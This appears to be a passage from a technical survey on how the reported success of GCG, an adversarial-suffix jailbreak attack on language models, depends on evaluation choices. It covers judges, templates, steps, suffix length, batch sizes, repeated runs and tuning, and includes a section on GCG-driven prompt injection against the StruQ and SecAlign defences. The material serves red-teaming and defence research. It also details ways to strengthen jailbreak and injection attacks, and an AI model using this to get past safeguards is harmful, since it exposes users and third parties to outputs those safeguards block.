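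Many-trial rates are higher for a good reason, which is that the search may pass through a working suffix and then lose it. They are also higher for a bad reason, because every extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts a harmless response with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ attempts is

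$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With 250 independent attempts per request, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces at least one false success on 22% of requests, and a rate of 1% raises that to 92%. The inflation is probably much smaller in a real GCG run, because consecutive suffixes differ by one token and often draw similar responses. Still, a judge accurate enough to score one attempt per request may not be accurate enough to score many.

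Beyer and colleagues report a many-trial success rate of 91% for GCG on Llama-2-7B after 250 steps, while Zou and colleagues report a single-trial rate of 56% after 500. The experiments also used different requests and judges, but the way of counting probably explains a good part of the gap.

### Templates, tokens and number formats

GCG's success rate on Llama-2 depends on whether the target string starts with a token that stands for a space. Llama-2 begins each response with this token, which disappears when the program converts the tokens to text. The tokenizer does not add it to the target string, so the researcher has to insert it by hand. This step is easy to miss, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. Without the token, GCG has to steer the model away from a token it is very likely to produce, as well as make it agree to the request. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG both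 ways on the first 100 HarmBench requests, and its success rate was 91% with the space token and 63% without it.

A second experiment varied the implementation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including the chat template, token filter and number format. It again used 100 HarmBench requests, 250 steps and many-trial scoring. The chat template is the text and markers that wrap the user's message, and the token filter discards suffixes that a user could not type. The number format sets the precision of the model's stored weights, and int8 is less precise than BF16.

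| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended | strict | BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | strict | BF16 | 85% |
| Meta's recommended | *nanoGCG*'s own | BF16 | 78% |
| Meta's recommended | non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 73% |
| Meta's recommended | strict | int8 | 71% |
| no system message | strict | BF16 | 47% |

The researchers call all six rows best-effort implementations. Removing the system message had by far the largest effect. It cut GCG's success rate by 30 percentage points, much more than chance would produce with 100 requests.

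The other differences are less certain. At a success rate of 77% on 100 requests, the 95% interval is roughly 68% to 85%, so any one of the gaps of 1 to 8 points could be noise. Beyer and colleagues report a 14% lower success rate for the int8 model, but they compare it with the Hugging Face row, which also uses a different template. The int8 model's rate is 6 points lower than that of the row that differs only in number format.

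System prompts are also a likely cause of differences in the Llama-2 list, although no paper in it measured their effect on GCG. Zou and colleagues kept each model's default conversation template, while Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues left out the system prompt. Liu and colleagues say their own attack does poorly on Llama-2 with a robust system prompt, so omitting the system prompt probably helps an attacker on that model, but on Llama-3.1 omitting it made GCG weaker.

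### The choice of requests

The choice of AdvBench requests seems to matter less, at least when the sample is reasonably large. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis scored several prefill attacks on the first 100 requests and again on all 520, and each attack's success rate changed by at most a few points. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, so the result may not carry over exactly to GCG.

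Small samples also add uncertainty. The 68% from Guo and colleagues is based on 50 requests and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. The 43% from Liu and colleagues is based on 520 requests and has an interval of about 39% to 47%. The intervals don't overlap, so the number of requests alone doesn't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues chose their 50 requests to cover many topics with few duplicates, which may have made them easier or harder than the full set.

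### A reproduction that barely worked

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran GCG on three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B. With a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, GCG did about as well on Llama and Gemma as sending the requests unmodified, which those models refused more than 93% of the time. Their universal GCG suffix for Llama-3.1-8B worked on about 7% of requests.

They offer three explanations. Their program stops a run if the best candidate has not changed for 100 steps, which could lower performance somewhat. Published GCG scores vary widely anyway. And developers have probably trained newer models to resist well-known attacks such as GCG.

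The third explanation cannot be the main one for Llama-3.1-8B. Beyer and colleagues reached 71% to 85% on the instruction-tuned version of that model with a system message, and 47% without one. Their many-trial scoring raises GCG's success rate, but it would have to account for most of the gap between these results and about 7%. The settings also differed. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used suffixes of only 10 tokens and a top-k of 2,048, and they optimized their universal suffixes on all 25 requests from the start, whereas the 2023 method adds requests one at a time.

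An accident in the same project suggests how fragile a universal baseline can be. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had built a version of GCG that lengthens the suffix one token at a time, and they mistakenly ran it with a reworded target string meant for their new attack. On Qwen3-8B, the suffix found with the intended target worked on 1% of requests, while the one found with the reworded target worked on 57%. They suspect that the optimization failed in the run with the intended target, because its loss stayed unusually high. Whether the wording or bad luck caused the difference, a researcher with only that run would have reported a baseline of 1%.

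They rightly conclude from their low scores that readers should take their margins as relative to this particular baseline, not to the best that GCG can do. Their combination of three prefills beats their GCG runs by up to 82 points.

### One result, six margins

Suppose that a paper compares its new method with a GCG score from the literature. AutoDAN, in the stronger of the two versions that Liu and colleagues tested, serves as the example. It succeeded on 65.6% of the 520 requests on Llama-2-7B according to the GPT judge. Holding that result fixed and changing only the GCG figure gives these margins:

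| GCG figure | Source of the figure | AutoDAN's margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues, universal, training requests | −22.4 |
| 68% | Guo and colleagues | −2.4 |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues, single-behaviour | +9.6 |
| 43.1% | Liu and colleagues, same experiment as AutoDAN | +22.5 |
| 33% | Zhu and colleagues, as listed in *Sockpuppetting* | +32.6 |
| 23.7% | *AdvPrompter*, as listed in *Sockpuppetting* | +41.9 |

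Depending on which results are compared, AutoDAN can look clearly worse than GCG or almost three times as good. Only AutoDAN's 22.5-point lead comes from a single experiment that tested both attacks with the same requests, model set-up and judge. That lead shrinks to 15.4 points when success is judged by refusal phrases, because this method gives AutoDAN a lower success rate and GCG a slightly higher one.

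AutoDAN beat GCG on Llama-2-7B by 15 to 23 points in the paper that introduced it, but lost by 2 to 30 points a few months later, when GCG's reported score had risen and its own had barely changed. Liu and colleagues, who introduced AutoDAN, reported that GCG scored 45% by refusal phrases and 43% by a GPT judge. In Guo and colleagues' later paper, GCG scored 90% by refusal phrases and 68% by GPT-4. AutoDAN scored 60% and 66% there, within a point of the scores Liu and colleagues reported, although with only 50 requests such close agreement is partly luck.

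## Do more steps, longer suffixes, larger batches or repeated runs help GCG?

More computation and longer suffixes raised GCG's success rate by 20 percentage points or more in some experiments and changed almost nothing in others. Much depends on the model under attack, the rule for ending a run, and which suffix the researchers score. The evidence comes mostly from ablations, experiments that change one setting and keep the rest fixed. Researchers often ran these on only 50 requests, so a single request changes the success rate by 2 points and small differences mean little.

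### Steps

Xu and colleagues varied GCG's step limit on their 50 AdvBench requests. They searched each response for refusal phrases, and they also had GPT-4 rate it from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as a success. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| Step limit | Refusal phrases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 4 |
| 300 | 10 | 8 |
| 450 | 26 | 18 |
| 600 | 36 | 30 |
| 750 | 38 | 26 |

The number of successes, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 4 at 300 steps to 15 at 600, then fell by only two at 750. A baseline that stops at 300 steps, as GCG did in the comparison by Xiu and colleagues, or at the *nanoGCG* default of 250, would miss this increase.

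The plateau after 600 steps may not hold at larger budgets. If Xu and colleagues kept the batch of 64 from their main experiments and tested 64 candidates per step, their 750 steps used 48,000 evaluations, less than a fifth of the 2023 budget.

They ran a similar test on PAIR. With 20 to 100 queries per request, its GPT-4 score stayed between 4% and 16%, with no upward trend. Halving every method's budget to save computing time would therefore probably hurt GCG more than PAIR, even though the cut looks fair.

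GCG runs in JailTrickBench stop at the first response that passes the refusal-phrase check, so a higher step limit can help only runs that have not yet produced one. On Vicuna-13B, 92% of the final responses passed that check, but GPT-4 accepted only 14%. For at least 78% of the requests, then, the run stopped on a response that GPT-4 rejected. Raising the limit from 500 steps to 5,000 would not change those results without a stricter stopping rule.

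The clearest test of much longer runs uses prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is processing, such as an email or a web page. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) planted an instruction to print one fixed word and used GCG to search for a suffix that would make the model obey. An attack succeeded if the response began with that word, so there is no dispute over judges, and the target string is the attacker's whole goal.

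They attacked three models with no defence and with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which both train a model to ignore instructions inside the data it reads. They compared GCG with a stronger attack that starts from suffixes found on earlier snapshots of the same model's training. Plain GCG ran once with 500 steps and once with as many steps as the stronger attack had used on the same sample. For the Llama model with SecAlign, the stronger attack took about 3,100 steps on average in a test on 20 samples, roughly six times the default. Success rates on 50 samples, in per cent, were:

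| Defence | Model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, matched steps | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26 | 50 | 100 |
| StruQ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88 | 90 | 100 |
| StruQ | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 48 | 52 | 90 |
| SecAlign | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6 | 12 | 88 |
| SecAlign | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18 | 22 | 96 |
| SecAlign | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 32 | 32 | 84 |

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% to 100% of samples within 500 steps. Against SecAlign, it failed on 68% to 88% of samples even with as many steps as the stronger attack. The stronger attack found working suffixes for most of these failed samples, but GCG, starting from 20 exclamation marks, did not.

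Yang and colleagues describe the gain from extra steps as marginal. That fits SecAlign, where the largest gain is three samples out of 50, but not the Llama model with StruQ, where GCG went from 13 successes to 25. Extra steps seem to matter most when the model is strong enough to need more than 500 steps but not so hardened that the search stalls.

Plain GCG may also have taken fewer steps than the matched budget allowed, because it used the stronger attack's early-stopping rule. In the stronger attack, that rule ends only the current stage, and the next stage continues from the best suffix so far. Plain GCG has no next stage, so stopping early would end the whole run.

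Longer runs helped even less when one suffix had to work for many prompts. Yang and colleagues optimized a GCG suffix on ten prompts for 5,000 steps and tested it on 198 others. With SecAlign, it worked on none of them for Llama and Mistral and on 0.5% for Qwen. Running GCG for as many steps as the stronger attack left Llama at 0% and raised Mistral to 3% and Qwen to 3.5%. The stronger attack reached 75% to 90%.

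*Snare* (2026) reports a similar result for TrapSuffix, a defence that trains a model to resist suffix search. When the step limit for a version of GCG adapted to the defence was raised from 1,000 to 4,000, the average loss fell from 1.19 at 1,000 steps to 1.07 at 2,000 and kept falling slowly, but the success rate stayed at 0%.

A long run can make a suffix less effective when researchers test it on a different model from the one they optimized it on. Zou and colleagues saw success on closed commercial models decline late in a run, probably because of overfitting. GCG lowers the loss on the open models, and after a while it does so by exploiting quirks that other models do not share. Researchers who give a transferred baseline more steps and keep its last suffix may therefore end up with a weaker baseline. Saving suffixes during the run and choosing among them on a separate set of requests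 would avoid this, but requires extra queries to a closed model.

### Suffix length

Xu and colleagues also varied the length of the suffix from 10 to 100 tokens. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Suffix tokens | Refusal phrases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 (default) | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 18 |
| 70 | 88 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 54 |
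| 90 | 92 | 70 |
| 100 | 92 | 64 |

The default suffix length has the lowest success rate in this table, with one success in 50. Suffix length has the largest effect of any single setting in these experiments, and lengthening the suffix takes little extra compute.

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens with which to influence the model but leaves fewer search steps per token, so it is not obvious in advance that it should help. GCG changes one token per step, so 500 steps can change each position 25 times on average in a 20-token suffix but only five times in a 100-token suffix. In this experiment, the benefit of the extra tokens clearly outweighed the loss of steps per token.

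The refusal-phrase score jumps from 30% to 88% between 60 and 70 tokens. That is far too much for chance with 50 requests, and nothing in the algorithm changes at that length to explain it. Xu and colleagues describe a rise that then flattens out and do not discuss the jump. Until someone repeats the experiment, the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than the 70-token threshold.

The two ablations also conflict. Both should include the default configuration of 500 steps and 20 tokens, but the length experiment gives it a GPT-4 score of 2%, while the step experiment puts it between the 18% at 450 steps and the 30% at 600. The target model is not named in the plots. In the main benchmark, GCG's scores on Llama-2-7B were 2% with GPT-4 as judge and 8% by refusal phrases, and its scores on Vicuna-13B were 14% and 92%. The length experiment therefore appears to have used Llama-2-7B, but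 the step experiment matches neither model. The two results cannot be combined to estimate the effect of using a longer suffix and a longer run together.

If the length experiment did use Llama-2-7B, it changes how the whole benchmark reads. These are the GPT-4 scores for that model without any defence, in per cent, with the best longer suffix added:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG, 20 tokens | 2 |
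| PAIR | 6 |
| TAP | 12 |
| AdvPrompter | 20 |
| GPTFuzz | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 32 |
| AmpleGCG | 50 |
| GCG, 90 tokens (if the model is the same) | 70 |

Lengthening GCG's suffix to 90 tokens would move it from last place to first and turn AutoDAN's 30-point lead into a 38-point deficit. Choosing 90 tokens after seeing the results favors GCG slightly, but GCG beats the other attacks at all four lengths from 70 tokens upwards. A 90-token suffix is also not unusually long among these attacks, since AutoDAN's prompts run to 274 tokens or more.

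Researchers attacking hardened models have also found 20 tokens too few. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tests whether defences can enforce a trivial rule in place of harmfulness, that no response may contain the word "purple". On the defended models, GCG found working suffixes easily only with longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten starting suffix. Some of these searches used 100 to 300 tokens and 500 to 3,000 steps. Each suffix took 12 hours on average on an A100. The researchers say smaller settings could also have worked, but with a lower chance. They changed the settings together, so their results do not separate the effect of length from that of steps.

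However, longer suffixes don't always work better. In Yang and colleagues' stronger attack, universal suffixes of 25 and 30 tokens did worse on held-out prompts than shorter ones. A longer suffix can more easily overfit the training prompts, which doesn't matter when the attacker has a single request but hurts when the suffix has to work on new ones.

### Candidates per step and top-k

Xu and colleagues left the number of candidates and the top-k out of their ablations, so the evidence on these settings is indirect. A simple calculation suggests when the number of candidates should matter. Suppose that 0.5% of the swaps on the shortlists would lower the loss. A step that draws 512 swaps finds at least one of these with probability

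$$1 - 0.995^{512} \approx 92\%$$

while a step that draws 64 finds one only 27% of the time. When no candidate improves the loss, the 2023 version moves to a worse suffix, while the one that Liao and Sun describe stays where it is and wastes the step.

If 20% of the swaps would lower the loss early in a run, a draw of 64 candidates almost certainly includes one. Eight steps of 64 take about as much compute as one step of 512, apart from the extra gradient computations, and they can make eight improvements instead of one. Small batches are therefore probably efficient at the start of a search but wasteful near the end, when good swaps have become rare. A baseline with 64 candidates and only 500 steps may make early progress with little compute and then stall.

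The published scores are consistent with larger batches helping GCG, but they don't prove it. With a batch of 64, Xu and colleagues got an 8% success rate on Llama-2-7B, scored by searching for refusal phrases, while Zou and colleagues got 56% with 512 candidates. The choice of judge doesn't easily explain so wide a gap, because searching for refusal phrases usually gives higher scores than other methods. But the two groups used different requests, and their set-ups may have differed in other ways that matter on this model, such as the system prompt.

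Changing top-k adds almost no compute. With the number of candidates fixed, a larger top-k samples more from tokens that the gradient ranks lower, while a smaller one relies more on the gradient's ranking. The measurements in *ADAPT* give some support to either choice. The best top-k probably depends on the number of candidates and the suffix length, so a fair test would have to search over all the settings together.

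### Working suffixes that a run throws away

A default GCG run tests about 256,000 candidate suffixes and returns one, so it may find a suffix that works and discard it. To see how often this happens, Liao and Sun ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat on one randomly chosen AdvBench request and compared each candidate's loss with whether it jailbroke the model.

Candidates with a lower loss were more likely to work, but each step also had many successful candidates with a higher loss than the one GCG chose. On Vicuna-7B, GCG passed over even more working suffixes within 500 steps. These results come from a single request on each model, so they do not give a rate for AdvBench as a whole.

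When GCG finds a working suffix but selects one that fails, extra steps are a poor remedy. Checking more of the candidates would help more, but it takes a lot of compute, because each check requires generating a response and having a judge read it, while scoring a candidate's loss takes only one forward pass. Checking more candidates also adds to the risk of false successes.

Liao and Sun trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on successful GCG suffixes to write new ones. In JailTrickBench, it reaches 50% attack success on Llama-2-7B with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 2% for GCG. Much of that 48-point margin probably comes from two advantages over a default GCG run. AmpleGCG learned from suffixes that the usual selection rule ignores, and it gets many attempts per request (50 to 1,000 in the overview by Xu and colleagues). On Vicuna-13B, the margin is only 4 points.

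### Repeated runs

Running GCG again on a request it failed on may succeed. How much reruns raise the success rate depends on how evenly difficulty is spread across requests, which a single-run score does not measure.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one run breaks request $i$, and suppose that the runs are independent. The share of $N$ requests that at least one of $n$ runs breaks is, on average,

$$S_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

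A single run per request estimates only the average of the $p_i$. Take an average of 36%, which could arise in many ways:

| Chance per run | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% for every request | 36% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 72% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 36% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% for 36% of the requests, 0% for the rest | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

In the top row, five runs per request give a success rate of $1-0.64^5 \approx 89\%$. In the middle row, five runs succeed on nearly all of the vulnerable half of the requests and none of the others, so the success rate levels off at about 50%. If a paper reports 36% from one run per request, readers cannot tell which row applies.

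The top and bottom rows are the extremes. Extra runs add less for requests that are already easy, so repeated runs help most when all requests are equally hard. For a single-run score $m$, the score after $n$ runs must lie between $m$ and $1-(1-m)^n$. In the 2023 paper, GCG scored 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and AutoPrompt scored 45%, so five runs could give anything from 56% to 98% for GCG and from 45% to 95% for AutoPrompt. These ranges overlap almost completely, so AutoPrompt could overtake GCG if most of its failures were on requests it could break in another run, while most of GCG's were on requests it could never break.

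Real requests seem to differ in difficulty. Xu and colleagues attacked 330 requests in 11 categories, and success was higher for economic harm and political campaigning than for privacy violations or financial advice. With 30 requests per category, the exact differences are uncertain, but a flat 36% for every request looks unrealistic.

But many of the failures could probably be turned into successes, since the universal suffix in the 2023 paper did much better than the separate runs. Repeated runs would probably raise the 56% a fair amount, though not to 98%.

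Running the attack twice per request would narrow the range considerably. The useful number is the share of requests on which both runs succeed, which would be 13% in the top row of the table, 26% in the middle row and 36% in the bottom row. If researchers published the outcome of each run for each request, readers could make this estimate themselves. This would require one extra run per request.

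Suffixes from separate runs also vary widely in how well they transfer to other requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested more than 1,000 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2, each optimized for a single request, on other harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, while the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This variation may come partly from the requests the suffixes were optimized for and partly from the random draws in each run. A paper that tests transfer with one suffix from one run could therefore get a very different result with another suffix.

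Five runs at the default settings require 1.28 million candidate evaluations per request, so researchers might prefer to divide a fixed budget among several shorter runs. Whether that works depends on how much of its progress a run makes early on. In the step experiment by Xu and colleagues, runs of 150 steps succeeded on only 4% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. Five independent runs at that rate could succeed on at most 18% of requests, compared with 26% for one run of 750 steps, so splitting the budget evenly would have been worse.

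### Many short runs instead of one long one

*Breadth Beats Depth* presents BOSS, a method that divides the step budget unevenly among runs. BOSS starts with ten 30-step runs that share a starting suffix and differ only in their random draws. It continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each, then chooses the final suffix from all 14 results. The total is 300 + 200 = 500 steps, the same as one default run.

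The researchers optimized one suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200, using three random seeds, 20 suffix tokens and 128 candidates per step. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they transferred the suffixes to seven other models, the average success rate rose from 52.5% to 69.7%.

The title credits breadth, but BOSS also changes how the program chooses between suffixes. Standard GCG looks at the average loss over the training requests. BOSS also considers how many of them have a low loss and how high the loss is on the hardest half. The researchers tested versions that use this new rule at only one of the two points where the program makes a choice, with plain average loss at the other. They did this for GCG and also for GJO, a variant with a looser target. The success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, were:

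| Version | GCG | GJO |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 43.7 | 64.3 |
| Short runs, new rule for choosing which to continue | 55.0 | 76.8 |
| Short runs, new rule for choosing the final suffix | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Short runs, new rule for both (BOSS) | 78.7 | 82.7 |

The table doesn't include a version with short runs and plain average loss at both points, which would have isolated the effect of breadth. If the new rule never lowers the score, that version would score at most 55.0% with GCG, so breadth alone would account for at most 11 of the 35 points gained. With GJO, one of the two partial versions did slightly worse than the single long run. The new rule therefore probably contributes more than the short runs do.

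Adding more short initial runs did not always help. With the total fixed at 500 steps, the average transfer score often peaked at around ten initial runs. More initial runs leave fewer steps for continuing the good ones.

There are some reasons to be cautious about BOSS's numbers. BOSS cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195, although both versions take 500 steps with 128 candidates. It attributes the speedup to its staged search, but rearranging the steps does not remove any of them, so the two programs presumably differ in some other way, such as running several searches in parallel. The scores for plain GCG also vary surprisingly little between the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. In a second table, with suffixes optimized on a different model, all the standard deviations are placeholders still to be filled in, according to the caption.

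The baseline also differs slightly from the 2023 attack. It puts the suffix before the request and adds an explicit instruction after the request to begin with the target string. The 43.7% is a fair starting point for measuring the gain from BOSS, but it isn't comparable with single-run scores from other papers.

### Accepting a worse suffix on purpose

Another response to a stuck search is to let it occasionally accept a worse solution. Simulated annealing, an old optimization technique, does this less often as the run goes on. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-GCG, a version of GCG based on simulated annealing.

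T-GCG adds randomness at two points. When it draws up the shortlists, it samples tokens with a probability that depends on the gradient, where GCG simply takes the top 256. A temperature controls how random this is, and it falls by 4% per step, so it halves about every 17 steps. When T-GCG chooses the next suffix, it gives candidate $b$ the probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{-\Delta\ell_b/T_2}}{\sum_m e^{-\Delta\ell_m/T_2}}, \qquad T_2 = \alpha\,\ell$$

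where $\Delta\ell_b$ is the amount by which the candidate's loss exceeds the lowest loss in the batch, $\ell$ is the current loss and $\alpha$ sets the degree of exploration. With a loss of 2 and $\alpha = 0.005$, the temperature $T_2$ is 0.01. A candidate whose loss is 0.01 above the best is then 37% as likely to win as the best one, and a candidate 0.05 above it is less than 1% as likely.

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with AdvBench requests, the average success rates, in per cent with standard deviations in brackets, were:

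| Attack | Refusal phrases | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7 (5.1) | 39.9 (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6 (4.8) | 37.8 (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9 (3.6) | 31.8 (3.8) |

The better setting of T-GCG scores 5 points higher than GCG when judged by refusal phrases and 2 points lower when judged by GPT-4o. Both differences are within about one standard deviation. More exploration made the attack worse according to both judges. Tan and colleagues call these results preliminary and hope that finer tuning of $\alpha$ will bring larger gains, but so far there is no sign in the data that annealing improves GCG.

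The budget may have been too small for a fair test. Each run had 200 steps of 100 candidates, or 20,000 evaluations, which is 8% of the 2023 default. Tan and colleagues chose these settings to keep the computation feasible and expected the added randomness to make up for the small budget. But a search that deliberately accepts worse suffixes needs time to recover, and 200 steps leave little time for that. Their 4% score for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger model, is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a longer search might have done considerably better.

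Tan and colleagues attacked every request ten times with different random seeds, using 200,000 evaluations per request in total, not far below one default run. They report only the average success rate over the ten runs, which for GCG was 39.9% as judged by GPT-4o. That average is compatible with the ten runs together breaking anywhere from 40% to 99% of the requests. They could have shown what repeated runs add by counting the requests that at least one run broke, which would have needed no further attack runs.

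## Does tuning GCG close the gap to newer methods?

Tuning GCG closes part of the gap. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compared 33 published attacks, including GCG, on the same task with the same compute budget, then ran an automated search for better settings on 25 of them. This search could change several settings together, whereas the experiments in the previous section changed one at a time.

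Tuning closed slightly more than half of the gap between GCG's average result and that of the best tuned rival. On four of the five test models, the remaining gap is small enough to be noise. However, the task is not jailbreaking, and tuning made some other attacks worse.

### Forcing random tokens

Each attack has to find a 15-token suffix that makes the model write 10 particular tokens. Panfilov and colleagues draw those 10 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, excluding special tokens and sequences that would change when converted to text and back. The suffix is the model's only input, with no harmful request.

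An attack can get better at jailbreaking without getting better at searching, for example by using a target string that the model is more likely to write, starting from a suffix that already works on an easy request, or getting feedback from a judge. None of this helps with a random target, whose tokens have no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a method has to search well to lower the loss. A solution should nearly always exist, because 15 tokens leave room for an instruction to repeat the 10 target tokens, but no method has found such an instruction.

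The scores are token-forcing losses on targets not used in tuning. They are almost certainly averages per target token, although the paper defines the loss as a sum, because the weakest attacks score between 10 and 25, and a model that gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4 per token. If so, a loss of 4.43 means that the model gives target tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1.2%, and a loss of 2.51 means about 8%. Most of the attacks therefore fall well short of making the model write the whole target, and the comparison mostly ranks partial progress toward that goal.

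### A budget in FLOPs

Every attack gets a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Panfilov and colleagues estimate them from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes:

$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o), \qquad \text{FLOPs}_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding layer, and $i+o$ is the number of input and output tokens. A gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, so it uses as much compute as three forward passes. A GCG step with $B$ candidates uses as much as $B+3$ forward passes, and the number of steps in the budget is

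$$\frac{10^{17}}{2N(i+o)(B+3)}$$

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens (15 for the suffix and 10 for the target), the budget allows about 555 steps with 512 candidates each, which is close to one default run. With 64 candidates, it would allow about 4,260 steps. Longer prompts reduce the number of steps, to only about 140 for 100 tokens and 512 candidates.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also compares attacks by FLOPs and explains their advantage over running time. Processor, software and batch size can change the running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder. FLOPs also put gradient steps, calls to a helper model and calls to a judge on one scale.

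Giving every method the same number of steps doesn't equalize compute. The 300 steps that Xiu and colleagues gave each method took far more compute with GCG than with DJA. A FLOPs budget removes GCG's advantage, because attacks that rely mainly on gradients get several thousand steps for the same compute.

But when every method gets the same budget, a method's default settings may not suit it. COLD-Attack originally runs for 2,000 steps and reduces its noise in stages, the last at step 1,500. Xiu and colleagues cut the run to 300 steps, which would have left that schedule unfinished, so they shortened the schedule in proportion, moving the last stage to step 225. A search over settings can make such adjustments for every method.

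### Where default GCG ranks

With every method at its default settings, GCG has an average loss of 4.43 over five models and ranks eighth. These methods rank above it:

| Method | Average loss, default settings |
|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 |
| TAO | 3.26 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 |
| MAC | 3.85 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 |
| GCG | 4.43 |

The name "I-GCG" refers to two different attacks. In this table, it is a 2024 method by Li, Guo and colleagues that changes how GCG computes its gradient, and I-GCG-LSGM keeps only one part of that change. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for an attack that replaces several tokens per step, among other changes. Xiu and colleagues used this second attack as a baseline, and Panfilov and colleagues list its search method as MC-GCG.

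Many attacks that came after GCG rank below it. ACG, which the company Haize Labs presented in 2024 as a much faster alternative, has an average loss of 6.43. That claim was about jailbreaking, where a method can be fast for reasons that don't help with random targets. PGD (4.44) and ADC (4.47), which use continuous versions of the suffix, have nearly the same average loss as GCG.

The ranking partly depends on which models are in the average. Two recent GCG variants, Mask-GCG and SM-GCG, have higher average losses (5.62 and 5.71) than GCG only because of Gemma-7B, where their losses are above 12 and GCG's is 5.04. On the other four models, they average 3.94 and 3.98, and GCG averages 4.28. GCG's eighth place is therefore only a rough indication of how good it is.

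### What 100 trials changed

Panfilov and colleagues tuned the 25 methods with Optuna, a program that uses the losses from earlier trials to choose the next set of values to try. Every method got 100 trials, all on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then ran the 12 best tuned configurations on all five models with new random targets.

The average losses for GCG and I-GCG were:

| Model | GCG, default | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, default | I-GCG, tuned |
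|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B (used for tuning) | 7.62 | 5.32 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 4.89 | 3.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 2.05 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.44 | 2.01 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 3.43 | 2.51 |

Tuning lowered GCG's loss on all five models. The drop was largest on Qwen-2.5-7B (2.30), as expected, since the search used that model. But the loss also fell by an average of 0.88 on the other four, so the tuned settings are better in general.

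Seven methods beat GCG when every method runs at its default settings. When only GCG is tuned, it beats five of them and matches the other two, TAO and I-GCG-LSGM. A paper that compared any of the seven at its default settings with a tuned GCG would therefore show no clear improvement on this task.

Tuned GCG has the lowest loss of any method on Llama-2-7B, the model on which most of the early GCG papers reported their main results, but its lead is too small to mean much. Tuned I-GCG is only 0.11 behind, while the standard deviations are 1.0 for GCG and 0.8 for I-GCG. If each score were an average over ten targets, its standard error would be about 0.3. The lowest of several dozen noisy scores is also low partly by chance.

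### How the margin splits

When a paper tunes its own method but runs GCG at default settings, its margin over GCG combines the method's advantage with the effect of tuning. The five-model averages make it possible to separate the two. The table shows GCG's loss minus the rival method's loss, so a positive number means the rival is better.

| Rival | Both at default | Only the rival tuned | Only GCG tuned | Both tuned |
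|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 1.00 | 1.92 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 1.20 | 1.46 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MC-GCG | 0.55 | 1.23 | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| TAO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| AttnGCG | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.42 |

Tuning only I-GCG gives it a margin of 1.92 over GCG. Tuning GCG as well cuts this by 1.17, or 61%, to 0.75, which seems to be due to the method itself. The margin with both at default settings is not much larger, at 1.00, because tuning helps I-GCG almost as much as it helps GCG. So in this case, comparing the two methods untuned is fairly accurate, but tuning only one of them is very misleading.

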